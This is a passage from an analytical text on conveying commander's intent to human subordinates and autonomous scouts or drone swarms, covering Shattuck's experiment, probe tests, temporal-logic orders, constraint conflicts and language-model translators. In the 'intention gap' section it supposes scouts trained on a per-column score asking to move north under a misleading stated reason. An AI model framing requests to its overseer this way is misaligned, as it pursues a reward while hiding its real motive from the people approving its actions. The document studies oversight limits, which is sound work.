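Headquarters can check reception by comparing the stored order with the original. A wrong digit matters, since a scout that stores the end of the silence as 0200 will transmit an hour early. Repeating the order word for word proves only reception. A restatement proves more if it states something the order left implicit, for example that twelve lorries count as a column and nine tanks don't. The confirmation brief tests restatement and the backbrief tests planning. Neither does much to test adaptation, because both happen before anything has gone wrong.

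Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can adapt orders to circumstances. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, compare military command with air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where a distant supervisor gives plans to people on the spot. Local events that nobody anticipated often make those plans inadequate, so the people on the spot have to change them according to what they believe the supervisor wants.

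Holder (2017) distinguishes understanding an intent from following commands by whether a robot can adapt. His report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, grades robot tasks by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge they require. Carrying an object from one point to another requires little of either. Going somewhere undetected is harder, because the robot has to work out who could see it and from where. A robot that has to clear a route before the soldiers set off must decide for itself which objects and actions matter.

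The river order gives no reason for the radio silence, so even scouts who understood it perfectly couldn't be sure of choosing as the commander would at 0130. If they keep the radio off when the commander would have preferred a transmission, the fault is in the order, not in their understanding of it.

Asking would have settled the matter, but it has a price. A unit should ask when

(chance that its own choice is wrong) × (harm if it is wrong) > (cost of asking),

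provided the answer can arrive in time. At 2100 a question costs a few seconds of the commander's attention, so the scouts should ask about almost anything that could change what they do. At 0130 a question by radio breaks the silence and may expose the battalion. A unit that asks too often is also a burden, because the commander sent it out to avoid making every decision. The formula also requires the unit to have some idea of how likely it is to be wrong.

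A unit can have one of the five abilities without having the others. A learned policy might adapt well at the ford because its trials included many fords, even though it can't restate the order. A language-model agent might restate the order well but still watch the empty crossing until dawn. With a scripted vehicle, the programmer does the restating, planning and asking, so the commander has to find out whether the programmer understood the order.

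### Shattuck's experiment

In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Lawrence Shattuck, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, describes an exercise he used to test how well human subordinates adapt. It involved four active-duty battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

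Shattuck's team then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The team judged that the intent statement contained enough information to guide a response in both cases. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, then compared their answers with his own. With sixteen company commanders responding to two reports each, this produced 32 episodes.

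| Battalion commander's verdict | What the investigators found | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The decision did match his intent | 11 |
| Match | The company commander had misread the information and matched by coincidence | 3 |
| Match | The decision was substantially different, but "along the right lines" | 3 |
| No match | | 15 |

The battalion commanders therefore saw a match in 17 of 32 episodes, or 53%. Excluding the coincidences and the merely apparent matches leaves 11 of 32, or 34%. The coincidences are the human equivalent of the scouts' lucky night with the fourteen tanks. A headquarters that recorded only the verdicts would have wrongly counted the six excluded episodes as successes.

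All of this happened after two weeks of preparation and a briefing from every company commander, far more than most units get in war. The briefings covered the plans, but the situation reports described events in which the plans no longer applied, so an officer could really understand the plan at the briefing and still fail when given the reports.

The company commanders who succeeded specifically cited the battalion commander's intent when they explained their choices, which those who failed generally didn't do. The successful ones also first established where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. One officer who failed wanted to reposition his unit when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit its flank while it was moving. A few who failed refused to act without more information. Others had information about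 the enemy and didn't use it, or disagreed with their commander about the meaning of a tactical term such as "delay".

Some company commanders stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby endangered the whole operation's purpose. They made the same mistake as scouts that keep watching the crossing while a column uses the ford, so people as well as machines can read orders too rigidly. The officers who waited for more information show the danger of asking too much, because a unit that responds to every surprise with a question may have the same effect as one that does nothing.

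### What the 32 episodes can't show

If the 32 episodes were a random sample of independent cases, 17 matches would be compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 69%, and 11 matches with a true rate between about 20% and 52%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the episodes weren't independent. Each company commander supplied two of them, and only four battalion commanders did the judging.

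The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between the length of that service and their success. Holder finds this especially interesting because armies assume that familiarity improves understanding. But sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The experiment also had no group that skipped the briefings, so it can't show how much the briefings helped. And because the investigators chose surprising situations, the failure rate doesn't measure how often officers would fail on an ordinary night.

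The scoring has a deeper problem, which Keith Stewart of Canada's defence research agency points out in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether an answer matched the action they expected, but an intent usually permits several actions. Some of the 15 mismatches may therefore have been acceptable. The three decisions "along the right lines" may have been too, in which case the count should be at least 14 of 32. Stewart worries that scoring for identical decisions rewards subordinates who copy their commander and discourages those who find something better.

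He describes an alternative from Hone, Whitworth and Farmilo, untested when he wrote, in which the senior commander judges only whether a subordinate's orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. This suits machines better than Shattuck's scoring, because a planner may find a route or a way of spacing the scouts that the commander would never have thought of, and it would be odd to mark this as a misunderstanding. The weakness is that commanders can be generous, as three of Shattuck's were when they approved decisions quite unlike their own.

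Stewart also reviews a study that Peter Murphy conducted during an Australian Army experiment in 2000. Brigade commanders and their subordinates each ranked four possible responses to one-sentence scenarios by how well they fit the commander's intent. In one scenario, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but the case is a warning for commanders of swarms. Twelve identical scouts will often agree about what an order means because they run the same software, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence that they are right.

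### True-or-false probes

Shattuck's method takes weeks and needs a senior officer to judge every answer. A less laborious method is to give people short statements about what the commander wants and ask them to mark each one true or false. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (*Interpreting Commander's Intent*, 2007) used such statements, which they call probes, in an October 2006 exercise that the US Army Research Laboratory ran with the Singapore Armed Forces. The participants, mostly Singaporean soldiers, staffed a coalition headquarters and two brigades in a simulated peace-enforcement operation.

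The researchers wrote three sets of eight true-or-false probes, for the start, middle and end of each run. They based the probes on the scenario, briefings and, later, what they saw of the commander's meetings and messages. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's wish to avoid civilian casualties. A false one was that he would be pleased if the coalition got media credit for recapturing a naval facility. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

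A simple percentage of correct answers can mislead, because someone who marks everything "true" gets every true statement right. The researchers therefore used a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the person marks true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements they mark true. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0 on average, and so does someone who marks 90% of statements true regardless of their content.

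The two runs had different people in most roles. In Run 1, participants had email, text chat, a shared drive and meetings in person. In Run 2, they also had video calls, shared maps, whiteboards and joint document editing. Participants did much worse in Run 2, although the researchers had expected them to do better. Average d′ was 1.35 in Run 1 (21 people) and 0.49 in Run 2 (23 people), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For a person with no leaning towards "true" or "false", these scores correspond to judging about 75% and 60% of the 24 statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

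Confidence didn't differ significantly between the runs, even though the people in Run 2 understood much less of what their commander wanted. Subordinates who can ask questions have no reason to do so if they feel just as sure when they're wrong.

The result doesn't show that better software harms understanding, because the two runs differed in other ways. About two-thirds of the participants in Run 1 had served in peace operations before, against 18% of those who answered the question in Run 2. The commander in Run 1 had a stronger presence and made one officer responsible for ensuring that everyone understood his intent, while the commander in Run 2 pushed his staff to use every tool. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the tools may have overwhelmed the staff. The researchers based the probes on events during the exercise, so the probes in one run may also have been harder than those in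 the other. The finding about confidence is weaker still, since a test on 44 people can easily miss a real difference.

An earlier study by Andrew Leggatt found a similar pattern, though. In Stewart's account, more than 100 people in a headquarters spread across several countries judged probes that a US Marine Corps general had helped to word. Participants in non-English-speaking countries scored lower than the rest but were no less confident. Teams that worked more closely with the commander did better, almost entirely because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart's explanation is that orders concentrate on what commanders want, so subordinates have to infer what commanders don't want from things nobody wrote down.

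Probes for the river scouts should therefore include many false statements that sound reasonable. One example is "The scouts may wait for the end of the column before reporting, so as to give an exact count", which is false because a long column would take more than five minutes to pass. Another is "A scout may cross the river briefly to confirm a sighting". A language-model agent can answer thousands of these before a mission, far more than a human company commander would agree to answer. But the answers show only that the agent can recognise the right choice in words, and language models sometimes explain a rule correctly and then misapply it. A planner or a learned policy can't answer probes, so engineers would have to turn each one into a simulated situation and watch what the unit does.

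### Can a machine receive an intent?

Some critics think that all this testing misses the point, because machines don't understand anything and so a commander cannot give them an intent. Two claims that different people make separately supply most of the case:

1. An intent leaves the recipient to decide what to do when the plan fails, so it guides only a recipient who grasps what the commander is trying to achieve.
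2. To grasp this, the recipient must understand that the commander has goals, beliefs about how to reach them, and intentions to act on them.
3. Software has no such understanding. It responds to patterns in its inputs.
4. A commander therefore can't give software an intent, only instructions.
5. Whatever the instructions leave open, nobody has decided.

The claim that software doesn't understand people's goals, beliefs and intentions comes from *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, by Bridewell of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Writing in 2022 about systems such as Siri, Alexa and DALL-E, he proposed closing this gap by giving software mental states that mirror the ones people attribute to each other. On his view, the third premise describes the programs of the time and could become false. Today's language-model agents talk fluently about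 a commander's goals, so the premise is harder to assert without argument, but their fluency doesn't refute it.

Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that algorithms perceive patterns but not context, and so fail to understand how people behave in war. Her main concern is weapons that target people, which might not recognise that someone is surrendering. The unarmed scouts face an easier problem, but they too need context. To interpret engine noise, for example, they need to know whether it comes from the battalion's own supply lorries or from the far bank.

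In an episode of the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen discusses whether language models have anything like intentions, as distinct from beliefs. He looks for a state that directs action, takes part in planning and involves commitment. He concludes that current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects but not in others. If he is right, the third premise is too simple. Commitment also matters in practice, because a scout that accepts the radio silence at 2100 must still be keeping to it when the column appears at 0130.

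The functional reply is to reject the second premise. A commander needs the unit to choose acceptably across the cases that matter, whether or not it has any inner grasp of the commander's mind. Lawyers already reason this way. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it to assign blame or manage risk, so intent in law has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring a system's "functional intentionality" in levels, so that people can match their oversight to its level.

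The legal comparison is of limited use to the commander, who at 2100 has to predict what the scouts will do. A court usually assigns intent after the event, when it knows what happened and has to decide who should bear the consequences. A judge could reasonably find that the scouts "intended" to abandon the crossing, but that finding would not have helped the commander foresee it.

For prediction, the functional view can be made exact. List the cases that might arise on a mission. For each case c, let p(c) be the chance that it arises and s(c) the chance that the unit then chooses something the commander would accept. The unit's functional understanding is

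U = Σ p(c) × s(c),

where Σ means adding up over all the cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nothing unusual happens on 90% of nights and the scouts then choose acceptably 98% of the time. On 7% of nights a column arrives during the silence, and they choose acceptably half the time. On the other 3% a column uses another ford, and they choose acceptably one time in ten. Then

U = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.07 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.882 + 0.035 + 0.003 = 0.92.

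On nights with a surprise, which are the nights for which the commander stated an intent, the scouts choose acceptably only 38% of the time (0.038/0.10). Their overall score of 92% makes them seem to understand their orders better than that, so anyone who defines understanding by conduct should report the surprise nights separately.

The harder objection is that the sum covers only the cases on the list. Suppose that in every trial with engine noise upstream, the scouts sent one scout to look, and it found a column each time. They may have learned to look for threats to the battalion, or simply to go towards engines. Both rules produce the same test results, but they would lead the scouts to act differently if the enemy played a recording of engines upstream to draw them away from the crossing. Testers can add decoys to the list, but some other pair of rules will still produce the same results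 on every test and different behaviour in a case nobody thought of.

Defenders of the functional view answer that people present the same difficulty. A battalion commander can't directly observe what a company commander has understood either, and judges by what the officer says and does. Commanders also assume that an officer with the same training will think roughly as they do. Shattuck's results suggest that this assumption is less reliable than armies suppose, since the officers he studied shared an army and a doctrine but still often disagreed.

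That answer lowers the standard for people more than it raises confidence in machines. Shattuck's officers also failed in different ways, so one company's mistake would not necessarily be repeated by the next. If twelve scouts each have an independent 0.5 chance of choosing badly, the chance that all twelve do is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. If they run the same software and see much the same thing, that chance could be close to one in two. An untested case is therefore more dangerous with a swarm of identical machines than with a dozen lieutenants.

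### The intention gap

If tests can't cover every case, a commander might try to look inside the machine. In an April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz calls it an illusion to think that people can step in during a war that runs on AI, because nobody fully understands how these systems work inside (Maoz, 2026, cited from the Italian edition, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*). He attributes the problem to an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its human overseer can understand before an attack. Keeping a person "in the loop" to approve each action doesn't close the gap, since that person approves an output without knowing what produced it.

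Such a gap could arise even when the scouts fire no weapons. At 2330 they ask permission to move two scouts north "to improve warning to the battalion". The request sounds like good initiative, and the commander agrees. But engineers had trained the scouts with a score for each column reported, and the northern road carries more traffic. The commander was in the loop and had time to think, but still approved something other than what the words suggested. Maoz wants research that would expose such differences, and favours combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, with methods from the study of human intention.

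*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a response to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, supports interpretability but objects to attributing intentions to machines. It argues that a thermostat doesn't "want" a warm room, and that describing a statistical system in terms borrowed from the brain may be a category error that sends researchers looking for something that isn't there. It calls for hundreds of published tests, each measuring how often one component of a military system fails and under what conditions. A machine would have to beat human decision-making on the same task.

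The main example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than a hundred children on the first day of the war there. A preliminary US military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence. A component that only checked the age of the data might have caught the error, and building it would not have required a theory of machine intentions. The example is a convincing argument for simple tests but thin evidence about AI, because the response assumes that a model helped select the target, while the American commander had confirmed only that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign. Hehir notes that the blame has fallen mainly on human error.

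The response also argues that command responsibility has never required an officer to understand a weapon's mechanism. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile needs to know how it performs, how it can fail and the rules for its use, but can leave the guidance algorithm to engineers. The comparison works for the scouts' cameras, because someone can measure their error rate in rain. It is weaker for the scouts' reading of the order, because nobody gives a Tomahawk a purpose and expects it to work out what to do when the plan fails.

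The two sides disagree less about method than about how much a list of tests can cover. When a commander can list the cases in advance, such as stale data or wet lenses, measuring behaviour is enough and talk of intentions adds little. But if the commander could list every case, a script would be enough and there would be no need to state an intent. For the remaining cases, evidence of which rule the scouts have learned would be useful, whether or not anyone calls that rule an intention. The interpretability results that the response cites concern how parts of networks work and automated searches for unusual behaviour. That research is far from showing an officer, before the scouts leave at 2200, whether they are looking for threats to the battalion or just following the sound of engines.

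## Writing orders that machines can follow and commanders can check

An officer can't look inside a scout to see which rule it has learned, but can write some rules in a form that leaves nothing to interpret. Software can check those rules against one another before the scouts leave. But somebody first has to translate the order from ordinary English, and mistakes in the translation are easy to miss.

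### From words to actions

The Pentagon wants commanders to give orders to machines much as they give them to people. In January 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked industry for software that accepts plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). His list has no entry for when a machine should stop or ask. The river order has gaps of its own:

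| What the machine needs | What the river order supplies |
|---|---|
| Goals | Watch the crossing, and report any column of ten or more vehicles within five minutes |
| Limits | Stay west of the river, and send no radio signals from 0100 to 0300 |
| Priorities | None, except the general rule that a constraint outranks the task |
| When to stop | At 0600 |
| When to ask | Nothing |

Suppose the commander speaks this order aloud. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and may turn "fifteen" into "fifty". In a step called *lifting*, a program then picks out the statements that can be true or false at a given moment, such as "a column is in view" or "the radio is transmitting". The next step, *grounding*, ties each statement to something the machine can sense or do, so that "west of the river" becomes a line on the scout's map. *Translation* then joins the statements into rules with words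 such as "always", "not" and "until". A planner makes a plan from the rules, and a controller turns the plan into steering and radio signals.

The names for the steps come from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which found that earlier researchers often confused them. The difference matters because a later step can't correct a mistake made in an earlier one. If grounding ties "column" to a detector that recognises only tanks, the scouts will ignore fourteen lorries even if the rules are perfect.

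### The river order in temporal logic

Ordinary logic handles statements that are simply true or false. *Temporal logic* adds ways to state when they are true. A common version, linear temporal logic, treats a mission as a single sequence of moments. It has a symbol for "always" (□), one for "eventually" (◇), and others for "next" and "until". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the order becomes:

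| Rule | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| West | At every moment, the scout is west of the river. | □ west |
| Silence | At every moment from 0100 to 0300, the scout is not transmitting. | □ (silent hours → ¬transmit) |
| Reporting | Whenever a column is in view, a report follows within five minutes. | □ (column → ◇≤5 report) |

The "≤5" is an addition to basic linear temporal logic, which counts steps and has no clock. An engineer can make each step one minute long and write out "now, or in one step, or in two", and so on up to five. Signal temporal logic, a related language, lets the engineer write the time limit directly.

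Without the always-symbol in front of it, the reporting rule would apply only at the first moment of the mission. Scouts that saw no column at exactly 2200 could then ignore every column for the rest of the night without breaking the rule.

### Finding the conflict before launch

The three rules don't yet conflict, because nothing in them connects reporting with the radio. A human reader makes the connection without noticing, but somebody has to give software a fourth rule, that the scouts can report only by transmitting: □ (report → transmit).

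Suppose a column comes into view at 0130. The reporting rule requires the scouts to report it by 0135, and the radio-only rule requires them to send that report by radio. The silence rule forbids transmission from 0130 through 0135, so the scouts cannot obey all of the rules.

An engineer can find this with a *satisfiability solver*, a program that searches for a combination of true and false values that meets a set of conditions. The engineer has to check whether the scouts can comply whatever the enemy does, and computer scientists call rules that pass this test *realizable*. Checking only whether all the rules can hold on some night is not enough, because the solver will find a night on which no column comes, and the enemy decides when columns come.

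A simple method is enough for an order this short. The engineer runs the solver once for each of the night's 480 minutes, assuming that the scouts first see a column at 2200, then at 2201, and so on. Every run from 0100 to 0254 fails. The run for 0255 succeeds because the scouts can report the column at 0300, when the silence ends. The rules therefore fail for 115 of the 480 minutes, or 24% of the night.

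Many solvers can also return a small group of rules that can't all be true at once. Here they are the silence, reporting and radio-only rules, so the commander knows that moving the scouts won't help but that another way of carrying messages might. A scout travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes. If the battalion is closer than that on the west bank, a scout can carry the message there, so the radio-only rule is false and the conflict disappears.

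A commander would need this result in English. *ClarifySTL* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Raman and colleagues, *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, about explaining in natural language why a robot can't achieve a task. After launch, a runtime monitor can also compare the scouts' behaviour with the formulas.

### What the rules leave out

A scout with mud over its lens can obey every rule in the table by staying west and keeping quiet, because it never sees a column that it would have to report. The engineer can address this by adding a rule that the scout must always be watching the crossing, but that worsens the problem at the northern ford, since a scout that goes to look at the ford now breaks a rule.

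The order's purpose is for the battalion to receive a warning whenever a column crosses the river. The scouts can't guarantee this, because the enemy might cross where no sensor reaches. If the purpose is written as a rule, a program that checks whether the scouts can comply whatever the enemy does will reject the order as impossible. The purpose works better as something to achieve as often as possible, which a plain true-or-false rule can't express.

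The rules also rest on unstated assumptions: the scouts' clocks agree with the battalion's, the river is where the map shows it even after heavy rain, and two columns that appear two minutes apart each get their own report. The reporting formula doesn't enforce the last of these, because it would accept a single message that mentioned only one column. Hepworth and colleagues note that a statement of commander's intent often includes assumptions and resources as well as limits. An engineer can formalise any assumption, but only once somebody has thought of it. The solver, for example, found the 0130 conflict only because somebody had thought to add the radio-only rule.

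The rules don't record trade-offs either. A report after six minutes breaks the reporting rule exactly as much as no report at all.

### Three ways to settle the conflict

At 0130 the scouts can transmit, wait until 0300, or send one scout back with the message. If the messenger takes twenty minutes, the warning arrives at 0150, fifteen minutes past the deadline.

With *fixed constraints*, all three options are unacceptable and the planner returns no plan. The scouts then follow whatever default the engineers wrote for that case. If the default is to stay put and do nothing new, they will wait until 0300, although nobody chose that. The scouts can't ask without breaking the silence, so the commander has to decide before 0100 what they should do, for instance in an advance control directive, which records what the scouts may do while nobody can reach them.

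With *ranked constraints*, a lower rule gives way to a higher one when they conflict. If silence ranks above reporting, the scouts won't transmit. Waiting and sending a messenger both miss the deadline, so the scouts will choose the messenger only if the officer adds a further rule, "then keep the delay as short as possible". If reporting ranks above silence, the scouts transmit at once. An officer can easily state and check a ranking, but it is rigid. If silence ranks higher, no number of enemy vehicles would justify even a one-second transmission.

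*Weighted costs* put a price on each departure from the order and choose the cheapest option. With invented prices of 60 for breaking the silence, 1 for each minute past the deadline and 5 for each scout taken off the watch, the costs are:

| Option at 0130 | Silence | Minutes late | Scouts away | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit at once | Broken | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait until 0300 | Kept | 85 | 0 | 85 |
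| Send a messenger | Kept | 15 | 1 | 20 |

The scouts again send a messenger. But with these penalties, the one for sending a messenger happens to equal the journey time in minutes, so the scouts will break radio silence if the battalion is more than an hour away by messenger. If they can't send a messenger at all, they will transmit if they see a column before 0155 and stay silent if they see one later, although the commander ordered two hours of silence and didn't mention a cutoff at 0155.

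Weights are suitable when the silence only keeps a frequency clear, because it can then be traded against delay. If a transmission would bring artillery down on the battalion, the silence should stay fixed or rank at the top, with weights only for the choices below it. Few officers could say whether a silence is worth 60 minutes of delay or 90, and a small change in that number can reverse what the scouts do. Engineers should therefore show the commander both the weights and the points at which the decision changes, such as the one-hour journey.

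### RECITAL

The order in the river example fits on a card, but a real mission also has rules of engagement, which limit where and how forces may act, and arrangements for who controls each vehicle. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, argue that control often fails because intent, rules and authority reach people separately. They propose a common language for all three called RECITAL ("Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language").

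RECITAL is closer to a plan for organising information than to a logic. It combines ordinary text, maps, pictures and narration to present the same mission at six levels of detail. The top level lasts at most ten seconds, the fourth is a briefing of up to half an hour for a higher authority, and the sixth holds technical details and logs for people to open when needed. The levels draw on construal level theory, a psychological theory about when people prefer abstract or specific information.

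The example is a fictional hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The rules of engagement forbid drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. The sensor on one ship's drone finds mines only from 2,000 feet or lower, and one corner of the search area lies about 9.5 nautical miles from the coast, so that drone can't legally search that corner. This is the same kind of conflict as the one at 0130, and a solver would find it immediately. The altitude rule appears at the fourth level of detail, but the sensor's altitude limit and the distance to the coast appear only at the fifth, so a senior officer who approved the plan at the fourth level would not see the problem.

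The scenario also covers handing back authority. A drone finds a suspected mine so close to a keep-out zone that its map can't show which side of the line the mine is on. In a RECITAL system, the operator would see an alert on screen, and the drone would return control to them for that part of the mission. The scouts could hand over control this way at midnight but not at 0130, when there is nobody to take it.

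McDermott and Folds built a simple user interface that plays the mine-hunting story at the different levels. The software that would scan for new information and raise the alerts is still only a placeholder in their model, and they describe the research as "highly conceptual". They haven't shown that a drone can follow RECITAL or that officers make fewer mistakes with it.

### JSwarm

A language for swarms can be far smaller. Many swarm programs move each robot by adding up forces that pull it towards some things and push it away from others. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) noticed that Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory, builds its verbs from just three: *come*, *go* and *do*. In the swarm language they present in *JSwarm*, "come" means attraction, "go" means repulsion and "do" means staying in place.

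JSwarm has sentences for intents, behaviours and states. `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1` tells a robot sheepdog to herd a flock. A behaviour sentence can also specify a place, a delay and a duration. Each sentence about movement corresponds to a force in the robot's program, so the robot doesn't have to interpret the sentence and can describe its own actions in the same words.

Such a language can express only part of the river order. The watch on the crossing could be written as the intent `Scout1.Do.Watch.Crossing`, and the silence as a behaviour that starts after 10,800 seconds and lasts 7,200. But the language can't express "whenever a column is in view, report within five minutes", because none of its sentence forms has an "if".

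The forces are an example of weighted costs. In the sheepdog model, a sheep's movement is a weighted sum of its desires to join the flock, avoid collisions and escape the dog. Adding forces works well for flocking but can produce useless compromises in other tasks. A scout pulled equally towards the crossing and the northern ford may stop halfway between them, where it can see neither.

Abbass and colleagues demonstrate JSwarm with one worked example, in which a dog collects a stray sheep and drives the flock to a goal, announcing each step. They left trials with people for later. The example shows that an unambiguous message can still be wrong. The flock's centre is at (50, 50), and the dog has to drive it towards (100, 100). The dog should stand behind the flock, but the destination in its message is (75, 75). Unless the flock has moved a long way in the meantime, that point is between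 the flock and the goal, so the dog would push the sheep away from the goal.

### Language models as translators

Both projects restricted their language partly because software in 2022 couldn't reliably read free text. Language models have changed that, and researchers now use them to turn ordinary sentences into temporal logic or robot plans.

English and colleagues report that published systems often reproduce the expected formula exactly in more than 90% of cases. But if a system gets each rule right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a four-rule order entirely right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

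Most of those tests also leave out grounding, which is connecting a proposition to something in the world. They use placeholders instead, such as "proposition 1 until proposition 2". English and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with invented warehouse, search-and-rescue and traffic-light settings. Existing systems did well at lifting and translation, but their accuracy fell sharply when they also had to ground the result. In one example, the system must work out that "the long chair" is the object listed as a bench. An officer who says "the old bridge" creates a similar problem, and a wrong answer could send the scouts to the wrong crossing.

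The benchmark is a limited guide to military orders. Its sentences come from 43 patterns, and some are very stilted. It also shows how much English leaves implicit. One sentence has the form "if this happens, then that follows", but its official formula begins with "always", which the sentence doesn't contain. A translator that followed the text literally would be marked wrong, and in the river example it would produce the rule that applies only at 2200.

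Other errors concern the plan. Majeed and Majid (2026) list unsupported actions, malformed programs and unsafe plans in *CommandSwarm*. Their system turns speech or text into a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks and actions that a robot works through repeatedly. One filter screens commands for safety, and a conventional program then checks the finished tree against a list of permitted actions. This check would catch an instruction for the scouts to lay smoke when they carry none, but not an instruction to transmit at 0130, because transmitting is on the list.

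Malformed output is the easiest error to prevent, though a well-formed rule can still misstate the order. As its title suggests, *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) restricts the model's output to the grammar of the logic. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free writing with questions that have fixed answers. For the scouts, one question might be whether a rule applies always or only once. On three benchmarks, the 2026 paper's translator matched or beat the best language models that can run locally, using as little as a tenth of the time and energy. That would help a scout that had to interpret a changed order without a link to a data centre.

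Success in a mission is a stricter test than matching a formula. Ji, Hu and colleagues report in *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* that their drone swarm succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with expert manual control. When a language model issued commands directly, without their framework, the rate was 11%. The framework also uses a language model, so the gap suggests that the surrounding software matters at least as much as the model's command of English.

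A translation system can also request clarification when its confidence is low. English and colleagues describe ConformalNL2LTL, a system that passes a sentence to a person when its statistical confidence falls below a threshold, and *ClarifySTL* makes clarifying the requirements part of the translation. Such requests help only if they cover the sentences the system would otherwise mistranslate.

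### Reading the rules back

Few commanders can read temporal logic, so an obvious check is to translate the rules back into English and show them to whoever gave the order. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people catch this way in military orders, but we can still work out which kinds of error would be visible in the translation.

If the silence rule comes back as "0100 to 0200", the commander will probably notice the wrong times, but rounding can hide smaller errors. In one JSwarm message, a dog has been collecting a sheep for 160 seconds, which Abbass and colleagues paraphrase as "for 3 min". If the scouts' five-minute deadline had become 320 seconds, similar rounding would still give "five minutes".

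Translating the formula back into English may not reveal how an ambiguous phrase was interpreted. "Within five minutes" could run from the first vehicle or from the tenth, when the group first counts as a column. The formula must use one of these, but a fluent back-translation may repeat the commander's own words and hide which one. The risk is greater if the same language model translates in both directions and has access to the original order, because it may restate the order instead of the formula. A simple program that converts each symbol into a fixed phrase produces uglier English but can't silently correct a mistake in the formula.

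A commander can't spot grounding errors by reading the formula. It still contains the label "column" even if the detector behind that label counts only tanks.

The commander can learn more from sample nights. English and colleagues pair each formula with one invented sequence of events that obeys it and one that breaks it. An engineer could likewise show the commander a few possible nights and whether each one satisfies the rules. Suppose that on one night the scouts see a column at 2330 and send no report, yet the night satisfies the rules. The commander would immediately see a problem, and the engineer would find that "always" was missing. The engineer would need to choose the nights carefully. A formula missing its five-minute limit would correctly accept a night with a report after four minutes and reject a night with no report. Only a night with a report after seven minutes would expose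 the error.

### Spoken orders to drone swarms

People already instruct swarms in ordinary language in laboratories. In a showcase in *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a robot summarised the swarm's activities for a person and then correctly followed an instruction to depart from its original task, though one showcase doesn't establish a success rate.

The main military effort is the competition that Donovan's request opened. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. Most drones now need at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The orchestrator would let a service member without special training direct a whole group.

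OpenAI's technology appeared in at least two of the successful entries, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Two of the sources said that it would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would have no part in flying the drones, integrating weapons or choosing targets. Translation can still affect where the drones go, because if the translator puts "the old bridge" in the wrong place, the software that flies them receives the wrong location.

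The Los Angeles Times described a six-month competition, and in November 2026 the Pentagon said the programme had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that results would follow once the competition ended. Until then, outsiders have no figures for how often the entries misread an order. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* questions whether voice will speed up command or just add another layer, and notes that swarming is largely unproven in combat.

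British soldiers have spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft, according to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The trials help the British Army judge whether a swarm can complete realistic battlefield tasks, which is separate from whether it has understood a spoken order.

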